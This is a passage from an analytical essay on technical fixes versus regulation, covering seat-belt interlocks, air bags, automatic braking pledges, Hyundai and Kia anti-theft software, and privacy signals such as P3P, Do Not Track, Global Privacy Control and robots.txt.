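The law also made alternatives to the interlock harder to adopt. NHTSA now had to hold public hearings before requiring any restraint other than a seat belt, and Congress gave itself 60 days to reject any such rule. Later in 1974, Congress abolished the grants it had created a year earlier for states that passed belt laws. No legal rule replaced the interlock, and anger at the device affected air bag regulation for another decade. The public was still open to other safety equipment, however. In a 1978 national survey, people preferred automatic protection, by two to one,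 to an interlock or a belt law with fines.

### State Farm and the Dole decision

The Transportation Department adopted a new automatic restraint rule in the late 1970s. Under President Ronald Reagan, NHTSA first delayed the rule and then rescinded it. It did so because it expected owners to bypass the requirement. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, and people might use those no more than ordinary belts.

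The insurer State Farm challenged the rescission, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that it was arbitrary and capricious. As Albaum recounts, the agency had not seriously considered requiring only air bags, or automatic belts that could not be detached. It had to consider devices that were harder to defeat, even if owners were likely to detach the belts that allowed it.

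In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule. It required automatic restraints in 10 percent of each manufacturer's cars built after 1 September 1986, then 25 percent, then 40 percent, and in every car built after 1 September 1989. The rule also allowed laws to displace the technical fix, a reversal of the usual order. The department would cancel the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the national population had passed belt laws that met its conditions, which included a fine of at least $25 and no exemptions except medical ones.

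This exchange seemed reasonable given the department's estimates. Only about one person in eight wore a belt. Compared with that level of use, the department's middle estimate was that air bags alone would save 6,190 lives a year once every car had them. Belt laws in every state would save 3,220 if they raised use to 40 percent, and 6,720 if they raised it to 70 percent. Automatic belts, which owners could disconnect, would save 6,270 if 70 percent of people used them but only 750 if 20 percent did. The air bag estimates relied on engineers' judgements because too few cars had air bags to provide statistics.

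Opponents called the escape clause the "trapdoor". Carmakers founded a group, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for state belt laws. Insurers and safety groups wanted belt laws too, but they worked to make each law fail at least one federal condition. New Jersey amended its law to cap the fine at $20. California's law would lapse if the department counted it towards the two-thirds. The tactic succeeded, and the full requirement for automatic restraints went ahead in April 1989.

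Americans got both the device and the law, but the bargaining left many of the laws weak. By the end of 1986, only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws let police stop a driver just for being unbelted. Dole's deputy, James Burnley, later said the tactic had dismayed him and Dole, because the federal conditions were meant to make the laws enforceable.

### Automatic belts give way to air bags

Carmakers first chose automatic belts, which were cheaper than air bags. In the most popular design, a motor pulled the shoulder belt along a rail above the door, but the occupant still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. People who forgot the lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. General Motors attached a combined lap and shoulder belt to the door, so that it would close around the occupant when the door shut. Most people unlatched it to get out and used it as an ordinary belt.

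Drivers were less likely to wear automatic belts that were easy to disconnect. In 1987, 99 percent of drivers whose cars had motorised belts with no disconnect wore them, compared with 77 percent of those with unmotorised lap and shoulder belts. By 1991 use of every automatic type had fallen. NHTSA estimated in 1992 that motorised shoulder belts with no disconnect cut deaths by 16 percent compared with manual belts worn at the low 1983 rate. The same belts with a disconnect cut deaths by 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. By then, greater use of manual belts alone had cut deaths by 10 percent.

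Air bags spread partly because Dole had favoured them. During the phase-in, a car with an air bag for the driver and automatic protection for the front passenger counted as one and a half cars towards the manufacturer's quota. Ford then persuaded NHTSA to accept cars with only a driver's air bag until 1993, while engineers worked on the passenger side. Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, had fought air bags for years, but in 1988 he announced that they would become standard equipment. In March 1990 two Chryslers with air bags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one had been wearing a belt. Stories like this created strong demand. Air bags were in 27 percent of new cars in the 1990 model year and in almost all new cars by 1995.

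In December 1991 Congress ended the choice among automatic restraints and specifically required air bags and manual belts. Automatic belts had become obsolete, and air bags were now required by statute. Air bags also spread in Europe, where no law required them, so regulation doesn't fully explain their adoption. But the American rule had sustained the technology through years of resistance from manufacturers, and American crash experience attracted European buyers.

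In the first large study of deaths, IIHS compared cars with driver air bags to similar cars without them. Driver deaths were 28 percent lower in frontal crashes and 19 percent lower in all crashes. Later estimates for air bags without belts were lower. The Transportation Research Board estimates that an air bag alone reduces deaths by 10 percent and a belt alone by about 45 percent. On those figures, giving air bags to 100 unbelted people would prevent about as many deaths as persuading 22 of them to buckle up (10 ÷ 45 = 0.22).

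Air bags still required some cooperation from occupants. Regulators had acknowledged in the 1984 decision that air bags might injure or kill a child sitting too close, and once passenger air bags became common, they began to harm children and small adults. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups responded by urging people to wear belts and put children in the back seat, while engineers developed less forceful air bags.

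### How belt laws raised use

Observed belt use in the government's 19-city surveys rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987. Albaum attributes the growth up to 1991 to both state belt-use laws and automatic belts, but the timing suggests that the laws mattered more in those first years. Half the states had passed one by the end of 1986, when the requirement for automatic restraints had been in force for only four months and covered a tenth of new cars. Canada reached 92 percent belt use in 1994 through stricter enforcement, without relying on automatic belts.

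The protection from a law can also fade. IIHS found that belt use jumped when a state's law took effect and then slipped back. It stayed higher where police could stop drivers for being unbelted and did so vigorously. Penalties probably mattered too. In surveys from 1998 and 1999, belt use averaged six percentage points higher in states where fines and court costs totalled at least $30. The Transportation Research Board credits most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and publicised enforcement campaigns, such as North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket", which began in 1993.

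### When a choice of devices blocks a lawsuit

The 1984 rule also affected lawsuits by people who had been injured. Alexis Geier sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that a 1987 Honda Accord was defective because it had no air bag. Honda had complied with the federal standard, which did not require one. However, the federal safety statute contains a savings clause, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law (law developed through court rulings), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc*.

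In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Honda, five to four. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the majority held that the savings clause did not prevent this. Justice Breyer reasoned that regulators had designed the 1984 rule to introduce a variety of devices gradually. In a passage quoted in Crowell & Moring's *5 Breyer Opinions in Auto, Trucking Preemption Battles* (2022), he noted that Geier's claim would have required air bags in every 1987 car sold in the District, while the rule required automatic restraints of any kind in only 10 percent of a manufacturer's fleet.

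The interlock influenced this result about 25 years after its removal. According to the official summary of the decision by the U.S. Supreme Court (2000), the mix of devices was meant to build public confidence and avoid another "interlock-type fiasco". Regulators had let carmakers choose among devices so that the public would accept automatic protection, and that choice shielded carmakers from claims that they should have picked the safer one. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, warned federal judges against imposing their own ideas of tort reform on the states.

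Kotler (2011), in *Tort Reform and Implied Conflict Preemption*, argues that the Supreme Court gave lower courts little guidance on how to identify a federal policy or decide when a lawsuit would frustrate it. He says some judges relied on their own preferences instead, blocking claims in large areas of product liability law. Kotler is a firm critic of implied conflict preemption, and his account of judges' motives is harder to establish than the lack of guidance.

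The Supreme Court set a limit on pre-emption in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* in 2011. Thanh Williamson had died in a 2002 crash while wearing a lap belt. The federal standard let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap and shoulder belt in inner rear seats, so Mazda, like Honda, had a choice. ABA Journal's *Tort Suits Citing Car Lap Belts Not Pre-empted by Federal Regs* reports that the justices ruled for the family without dissent because preserving that choice was not a significant objective of the regulation.

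A standard can therefore block injury claims if it needs a variety of devices to achieve its purpose, but not if it only permits them. The distinction depends heavily on how officials explain the rule. Beck notes in a SCOTUSblog commentary that the federal government supported pre-emption in *Geier* and opposed it in *Williamson*, and that its view prevailed both times.

### Belt use and reminders today

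In 2025, 91.3 percent of adults in front seats wore belts, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The figure was 91.9 percent in the 35 states and the District of Columbia where police can stop a driver for being unbelted, and 88.7 percent elsewhere. The gap has narrowed from eleven points in 2002 to about three. Unbelted people made up about 9 percent of front-seat occupants in 2024 but 40 percent of those killed in daytime crashes.

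Reminders have returned as a way to reach people who don't buckle up, at first through voluntary action, like carmakers' later pledge on automatic braking. Around 2000, Ford introduced a chime and flashing light that repeated for up to five minutes, and early research found a 7 percent increase in drivers' belt use. As late as 2004, the 1974 law prevented NHTSA from requiring such persistent reminders.

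The eight-second limit no longer applies. In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to begin work on a warning for rear seats, and in January 2025 the agency issued a rule requiring one. The rule also requires a stronger warning for both front outer seats, whose first audible phase must last at least 30 seconds unless the occupant buckles up or a second warning takes over. It does not require an interlock. NHTSA estimated that the new reminders would save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year once fully in place.

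Carmakers originally had to comply by September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. Their trade association objected that testing new software on a single model usually takes 24 to 36 months. In April 2026, NHTSA moved both deadlines to 1 September 2028 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems*, 2026). It concluded that the delay would benefit society overall, but acknowledged that it could not quantify the costs or the lost protection.

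## Automatic braking pledges and anti-theft software updates

NHTSA had required the interlock and the automatic belt. In two later cases, at least for a time, it left manufacturers to address the problem without being ordered to. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. In 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering free anti-theft software to American owners whose cars were easy to steal.

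### What the braking pledge required

Automatic emergency braking uses forward-facing radar, cameras or lasers, with software that works out whether an object ahead is a vehicle and whether a crash is imminent. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) describes three functions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Unlike a seat belt, the system benefits even drivers who have never heard of it.

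The pledge covered the warning and crash imminent braking but not dynamic brake support. According to an NHTSA fact sheet (2016), a car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph and then hitting the target. That is still useful because a moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 15 mph it has 36 percent of the energy it had at 25 mph (15² ÷ 25² = 0.36). But no test went above 25 mph, and the cars did not have to detect pedestrians, though NHTSA promised more research on pedestrian detection.

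Nobody could enforce the pledge. Each carmaker wrote a letter of commitment and sent in annual figures, which NHTSA and IIHS published. The pledge covered "virtually all" vehicles, which came to mean 95 percent of a company's production, at first excluding cars with manual gearboxes. Large pickups and vans rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had three more years to comply.

### The petition for a rule

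Ten carmakers had made a first commitment in September 2015. In January 2016, two months before the full group of twenty signed up, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require all three braking functions by regulation. They argued that the technology was mature, that NHTSA had already agreed to start on a similar rule for heavy trucks, and that an unenforceable voluntary promise was no substitute for a standard. They also thought the pledge's tests were too easy. When the agency did not answer, they sued, and Joan Claybrook said in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* that "voluntary standards don't work".

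NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017, mainly because a rule would take longer than the pledge. A new rule often took six to ten years to reach every new vehicle, and the agency stood by its estimate that the pledge would be about three years faster. It also feared that setting requirements early would hold back a fast-changing technology. It expected the pledge, together with its own safety ratings and those of IIHS and Consumer Reports, to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and noted that the petitioners had not shown otherwise. The agency could still start a rule later if its reasoning proved wrong.

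This displacement is unusually well documented because NHTSA listed the pledge among its reasons for not regulating. One weakness in its reasoning is that it treated the pledge and a rule as alternatives, when it might have accepted the pledge and begun a rule as well. Justice Breyer had made the same complaint about comparing internet filters with age checks alone, rather than with filters and age checks together. NHTSA partly answered this objection by saying it had more urgent rules to write, including the one for trucks.

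Later events suggest that the three-year estimate was reasonable. Congress ordered a braking standard in November 2021, and the resulting rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, almost eight years after the order. If a rule had been started when the petition arrived and had taken as long, it would have applied from late 2023. With the two extra years that NHTSA now proposes, it would have applied from late 2025, close to the agency's original estimate. But the petitioners asked for easier tests than NHTSA eventually wrote, so their rule might have taken less time.

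### How quickly carmakers fitted the brakes

In the first progress report, NHTSA and IIHS announced that automatic braking was standard on more than half of the 2017 models at only four of the twenty companies. IIHS's later reports give the number that had reached 95 percent of their light vehicles:

| Year | Carmakers at 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
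| 2023 | 20 |

The deadline seems to have mattered, since several carmakers waited until it was near before adding the brakes. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram, went from 43 percent in 2021 to 96 percent in 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each rising by about 25 percentage points in the final year. Carmakers might have added the brakes anyway for better safety ratings, but ratings alone would be unlikely to produce four such jumps at once.

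Heavier vehicles took longer to equip. In 2023 General Motors had equipped 6 percent of its large pickups and vans with automatic braking, and Ford 78 percent. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the companies completed this part of the pledge in 2026. But the 95 percent target applied to a company's whole production, so a company that sold enough cars with automatic braking could meet it while leaving many of its heaviest vehicles unequipped.

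In 2016 IIHS expected automatic braking to cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent. By 2023 its research showed a 50 percent reduction, and it raised its forecast of what the pledge would prevent by 2025 from 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. IIHS made both forecasts by multiplying an effect found in research by the expected number of equipped cars, so they are estimates rather than counts of prevented crashes. The effect on rear-end crashes, which the pledge was designed to reduce, has a firmer basis.

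### The federal standard and its delay

The 2021 statute left the details to the Department of Transportation, and NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

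Stopping from 62 mph requires shedding nearly ten times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15 mph, and takes about six times the distance needed to stop from 25 mph. The software therefore has to determine whether to brake while the object is still far away and the sensors provide less information. Requiring certainty would make the car brake too late, while accepting weak evidence would sometimes make it brake for nothing, perhaps with another car close behind. Web filters involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

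The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency made small changes and kept the main requirements. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. The association challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules, and in February the court suspended the case at the government's request. It was still suspended in April 2026.

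On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency also asked for data on unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially puzzling because the department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic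 braking.

The 2025 test results support NHTSA's claim that carmakers need more time, but they also count against its 2017 prediction that the pledge and the ratings would achieve about as much as a rule. Carmakers went well beyond the pledge. Most systems now detect pedestrians, and since 2024 IIHS has tested cars at higher speeds and against motorcycles and trailers. But after nine years without a binding standard, cars still did not reliably stop from motorway speeds or detect people at night. A rule adopted in 2017 might not have achieved this either, because the petitioners wanted it to use the tests of that time.

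The pledge has given buyers automatic braking at least six years before the law requires it, twice the head start NHTSA predicted. But the pledge can't be credited with all six years, because NHTSA cited it when declining to start on a rule.

### Hyundai and Kia's missing immobilisers

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from running unless the car's computer recognises an electronic chip in the key. Federal standards did not require immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them. They were standard on 92 percent of other brands' 2011 models and on 17 percent of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. The two companies did not fit them to every model until 2023.

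For years the difference attracted little notice, and few people knew how to exploit it. The cars did not change, but videos explaining how to steal them spread on social media. KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia’s new anti-theft software* reports that thefts of the two brands rose more than 1,000 percent between early 2020 and the first half of 2023.

In February 2023 the companies began offering free software for many of the affected models. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that studies insurance claims, the driver has to lock the doors with the key fob to turn on the protection, and the car then starts only with a key in the ignition. A window sticker tells thieves about the update to discourage them from breaking in. About a fifth of the cars could not take the software, in some cases because they had no alarm, and the companies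 offered their owners a metal part that reinforces the ignition lock.

After the software became available, a group of state attorneys general asked NHTSA to order a recall. The agency declined, saying it had not found a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. Owners got the software instead of a recall, but because NHTSA cited the limits of the law rather than confidence in the software, the case for displacement is weaker here than with the braking pledge.

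### What the software achieved

The update worked fairly well in the cars that had it. ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates* reports HLDI's finding that theft claims were 53 percent less frequent for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update. These claims include thefts of parts and belongings. Claims for theft of the whole car, which HLDI identified by the size of the payment, were 64 percent less frequent.

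Owners chose whether to get the update, so some of the difference may reflect where they lived or how careful they were. Thieves who saw the sticker may also have moved on to a car without one, in which case the comparison overstates the update's benefit to owners as a whole. But some drivers probably forgot to lock with the fob, and the software may do more for those who remember.

The larger problem was that many eligible cars had not been updated. By December 2023, ten months after the launch, owners had updated 30 percent of the eligible Hyundais and 28 percent of the eligible Kias in HLDI's data. If the 53 percent reduction is right and thieves did not switch targets, updating 30 percent of cars would cut theft claims across all eligible cars by about 16 percent (0.30 × 0.53). The companies reported that about 60 percent had been updated by mid-July 2024, which would bring the cut to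 about 32 percent. Theft claims for the two brands were still unusually high that summer.

The braking pledge was the kind of fix Weinberg had in mind, because twenty companies made the decision and built the technology into new cars at the factory. The anti-theft update was also an engineering fix, but it required millions of owners to have it installed and then lock their cars in a particular way. A recall would have put the companies under a legal duty, but owners would still have had to bring in their cars, so it might not have been much faster. The pledge did nothing for cars already on the road, the only ones the update was meant to protect.

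### The settlement over the thefts

The companies agreed in 2023 to pay more than $200 million to settle owners' claims. The attorneys general continued their own investigation and announced a settlement on 16 December 2025. They allege in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* that the companies waited years to offer the software and that thieves could easily bypass it, and did. No court tested those allegations because the case settled. HLDI's figures stop in 2023, so they cannot show whether the software later became less effective.

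The settlement offers the metal ignition part free to owners of all eligible cars, including those previously offered only software. Owners have a year from the date of their notice to book an appointment, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*. The part works regardless of how the driver locks the car, but the owner still has to visit a dealer to get it. The companies will also pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves have damaged. People who had already installed the software, or had an appointment to do so, can claim for a theft or attempted theft on or after 29 April 2025, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

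Hyundai and Kia must also put immobilisers in every new car they sell in the United States. They had already been doing this since 2023, so the requirement makes their existing practice legally binding but does not extend it to more cars. Federal law still allows other manufacturers to leave the device out.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on the automakers than regulation does. Cities' claims against Hyundai and Kia were still pending when the states settled. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court revived insurers' claims for theft losses against the South Korean parent companies. The court ruled on whether the parent companies could face the claims in California, but did not decide whether they owe the insurers anything.

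## Machine-readable signals for privacy, crawling and counterfeiting

A machine-readable signal, such as a browser's request for privacy or a pattern printed on a banknote, has no effect until another machine reads it and acts on it. AI watermarks also depend on somebody running a detector. A car's automatic brakes, by contrast, work whether or not anyone else cooperates.

| Signal | Message | Reader | If the reader ignores it |
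|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | A website's privacy policy, in code | The visitor's browser | The browser cannot use the policy to filter cookies |
| Do Not Track | "1", from a browser | Websites and advertisers | Tracking continues |
| Global Privacy Control | "1", from a browser | Websites and advertisers | Data sales continue, but some states can fine the company |
| robots.txt | A list of pages to avoid | Web crawlers | The crawler copies the pages |
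| Banknote detection | A pattern in the note's design | Copiers and image editors | The machine copies the note |
| Printer tracking dots | A serial number, often with a date | Investigators | Nobody traces the page |

### Privacy policies for browsers to read

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a browser read a website's privacy policy on the user's behalf. It grew out of PICS, a labelling standard that let parents block web pages by rating. Cranor (2002), in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities*, writes that PICS began mainly as a "non-legislative alternative" to laws such as the Communications Decency Act. At a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop in June 1996, one of the PICS designers suggested labelling websites' privacy practices too. Some privacy advocates there warned that the labels would also need laws and enforcement. The World Wide Web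 Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, took on the project in 1997 and finished the first version in 2002.

The designers originally planned for browsers and websites to negotiate. A browser might refuse to give a home address, and the site could make another offer. They dropped negotiation because it was complicated, companies showed little interest, and it might not have benefited consumers. That left a standard format for disclosure. A site posted a full policy listing what it collected, why, and who received it. It could also send a compact policy, which summarised its use of cookies in a string of short codes, such as TEL for telemarketing. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser.

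Critics expected P3P to displace privacy law. EPIC's *Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000), a report by a privacy campaign group, predicted that it would delay other efforts to set standards, and pointed out that companies opposed to privacy legislation had helped fund W3C's work. In 1998, the European Commission had already rejected P3P as a substitute for law, arguing that it would shift the burden of protection onto users.

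In the United States, the FTC retreated from seeking legislation as P3P arrived. The agency had twice put off recommending a general online privacy law before asking Congress for one in 2000. In October 2001 its new chairman, Muris (2001), said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was "too soon" to conclude that such a law would work. He also praised P3P, saying it promised people much greater control over their information. But he gave other reasons for waiting, including the unreadable privacy notices that a recent banking law had produced, the unknown cost of a new statute, and the possibility of doing more to enforce existing laws. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, objected that companies as a whole were still failing to regulate themselves. P3P may have made waiting easier to defend, but the evidence that it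 displaced a law is much weaker than for automatic braking, where NHTSA cited the carmakers' pledge when it refused to write a rule.

The companies' interest in P3P also depended on the threat of legislation. Cranor (2013) recalls in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* that pressure from Congress and the FTC prompted the project, and that by 2002 the pressure had eased and most of the industry had lost interest.

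### Policies that meant nothing

Microsoft gave websites a practical reason to use P3P in 2001, when Internet Explorer began filtering cookies by their compact policies. By default, it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they had no compact policy or if the policy's codes indicated that a company collected identifying information without giving users a choice. However, the browser only searched for unacceptable combinations of codes. It did not check that a policy was complete or that its codes existed.

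Websites could therefore satisfy the filter with nonsense. In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was the invented code HONK, and Amazon later used AMZN. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) automatically checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. It found errors in 11,176, or 34 percent, and calculated that Internet Explorer would accept about 98 percent of the faulty policies.

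Some of the errors were innocent, such as swapped letters. Large hosting services also repeated the same mistakes across many sites, and one of them, Tripod, accounted for 23 percent of the faulty policies. When the researchers grouped sites by domain, the error rate fell to 24 percent. Less excusably, sites copied an invalid three-code policy that Microsoft's own support pages recommended to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking. The researchers found it 2,756 times.

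The tests also missed policies that were correctly written but false. A programming blog had published a string of codes that would get a cookie past any privacy setting. The string contained no error the tests could detect, and 4,360 of the sites used it. When Leon and colleagues examined 30 of those sites by hand, they could find no written privacy policy at 15, and none of the other 15 policies properly matched the codes. The true share of misleading policies was therefore probably well above a third.

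P3P had some potential legal backing. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on, and the FTC can act against deceptive statements. But Cranor found that by June 2012 the FTC had brought no public case over a false P3P policy. A court dismissed a private lawsuit against Amazon in 2011, largely because the customers had not alleged harm, though a judge later let one revised claim proceed. Facebook replaced its codes with a sentence saying it had no P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted that too. W3C had closed the working group in 2006. Microsoft kept supporting P3P until it released Windows 10 in 2015, according to *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022).

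### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, which researchers proposed in 2009, was much simpler. If a user switched it on, the browser added "DNT: 1" to every request, including requests to the advertising companies whose material appeared on a page. Mozilla and Microsoft added the setting to their browsers in early 2011. According to LWN, Apple followed in April 2011 and Google in November 2012. W3C set up a group in September 2011 to agree on what the signal required.

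The group never agreed. Advertising companies would stop showing targeted advertisements to people who sent the signal but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes, while privacy groups wanted most of the collection to stop. The final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, or using or sharing it outside the context it came from. It places no duty on a company that receives the signal, beyond setting out how a company can report what it does.

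The default was also disputed. The specification required the signal to reflect a user's deliberate choice, so a general-purpose browser could not send it automatically. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would do so anyway, and advertising trade groups said they would not honour the signal. They could reasonably argue that an automatic "1" was no evidence of the user's wishes. But a setting that users had to find would protect few people, as the low use of cable blocking on request had shown.

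The industry's main privacy body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, left the Do Not Track talks in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* records that the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, had left earlier that month and doubted that it would succeed. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies used the signal or planned to. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. By then the setting had become a small privacy risk, because a website could combine it with other details of a browser to identify the user (University of Oxford, 2020).

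A 2011 Senate bill would have given such a signal legal force, but it never passed, and there is little evidence on whether the W3C talks were the reason. California passed a law in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, so a company could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request, and scripts on the page can read the same setting. The difference is that companies covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must treat GPC as a use of people's right under the Act to stop companies from selling or sharing their personal information. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) dates the duty to January 2021 in California, July 2024 in Colorado and January 2025 in Connecticut.

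California began to enforce the duty in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million after the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring GPC. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined a national retailer $1.35 million for several violations, including failure to recognise GPC (LexBlog, 2025). InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* identifies the company as Tractor Supply. That autumn, California, Colorado and Connecticut were jointly investigating businesses that did not honour the signal.

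In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the highest penalty under the Act. The state's allegations covered Disney's entire opt-out system, including that Disney sent users of its television apps to other devices to opt out, knowing that this would not stop the apps from sharing data (Cooley, 2026). The penalty is small for a company of Disney's size, but the settlement also requires new procedures and regular reports to the attorney general.

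Compliance appears to have risen from a low level. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found 2,429 popular websites with a link for opting out of data sales in November 2022, and only 212 of them (9 percent) also respected GPC. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 45 percent of a different set of sites respected users' choices in April 2024, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don't Respect User Privacy*. The two studies chose and tested websites differently, so the rise from 9 to 45 percent is only a rough guide.

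In a less encouraging 2026 audit, the firm webXray reported that most of the popular sites it tested still tracked users who had opted out. CalMatters (2026) quotes its warning of possible "industrial-scale noncompliance". Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its tool to lawyers who sue over privacy violations. A site may also set a cookie without selling any data, so counting cookies can overstate illegal sales. California's privacy agency did not comment on the findings.

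From 2027, California will also require browser makers to include a setting that lets users send an opt-out signal. This should make the signal available to more users, because Chrome and Safari still had no built-in setting for it in 2025. But users will have to turn the setting on, and websites that receive the signal will have the same duties as before.

### What the comparison isolates

Comparing Do Not Track with GPC comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of legal backing. Both send a single digit from the same kind of software to the same kind of company. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, notes that every major browser adopted Do Not Track, so a lack of browser support does not explain its failure. GPC reached fewer users, but companies complied with it more.

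GPC and Do Not Track differed in more than legal force. GPC arrived about a decade later, after several privacy scandals and after Apple and Mozilla had begun to block many tracking cookies. Its request is also narrower, since a company that stops selling a visitor's data may still collect it for its own use. The request is narrower partly because of the law, which defined "sale" and "sharing" and so spared GPC's designers the argument that had consumed the Do Not Track group. No one measured compliance with the two signals by the same method. A cleaner test of the law's effect would be to send GPC to the same websites from California and from a state with no such law, and compare the responses.

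P3P's history suggests that enforcement matters as well as the text of the law. Regulators could have punished false P3P policies as deception but did not, and false policies became common. Almost two years after GPC became binding in California, 91 percent of the websites with opt-out links still ignored it. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of both older signals to a lack of enforcement, and say that compliance with GPC is improving steadily but slowly. Although one of them, Sebastian Zimmeck, helped create GPC, the fines and compliance figures broadly support their account.

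Kochar and colleagues also describe how AI agents could weaken GPC. A browser can attach the signal to every request because all of a user's traffic passes through it. An AI agent that books a trip may give the traveller's name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's, and the user knows only the first of these. The protocols that connect such agents generally have no standard way to pass on a privacy choice. The researchers built eight prototypes to show that developers could add one.

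### A courtesy between websites and crawlers

A web crawler is a program that automatically visits pages and copies them, usually for a search engine. In 1994 the programmer Martijn Koster proposed that each website keep a file called robots.txt that lists the parts crawlers should avoid. The file can give each crawler different instructions. For example, to exclude OpenAI's crawler from a whole site, the owner writes one line naming GPTBot and a second line disallowing everything. A compliant crawler reads the file before it requests anything else.

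The robots.txt convention made a crawling law seem unnecessary for most of three decades, though no legislature shelved one because of it. Search engines had good reason to comply because publishers who felt cheated could block them, while publishers benefited from admitting search engines because search results brought readers. When internet engineers published robots.txt as a formal standard in 2022, they stated that its rules were not a form of access authorisation.

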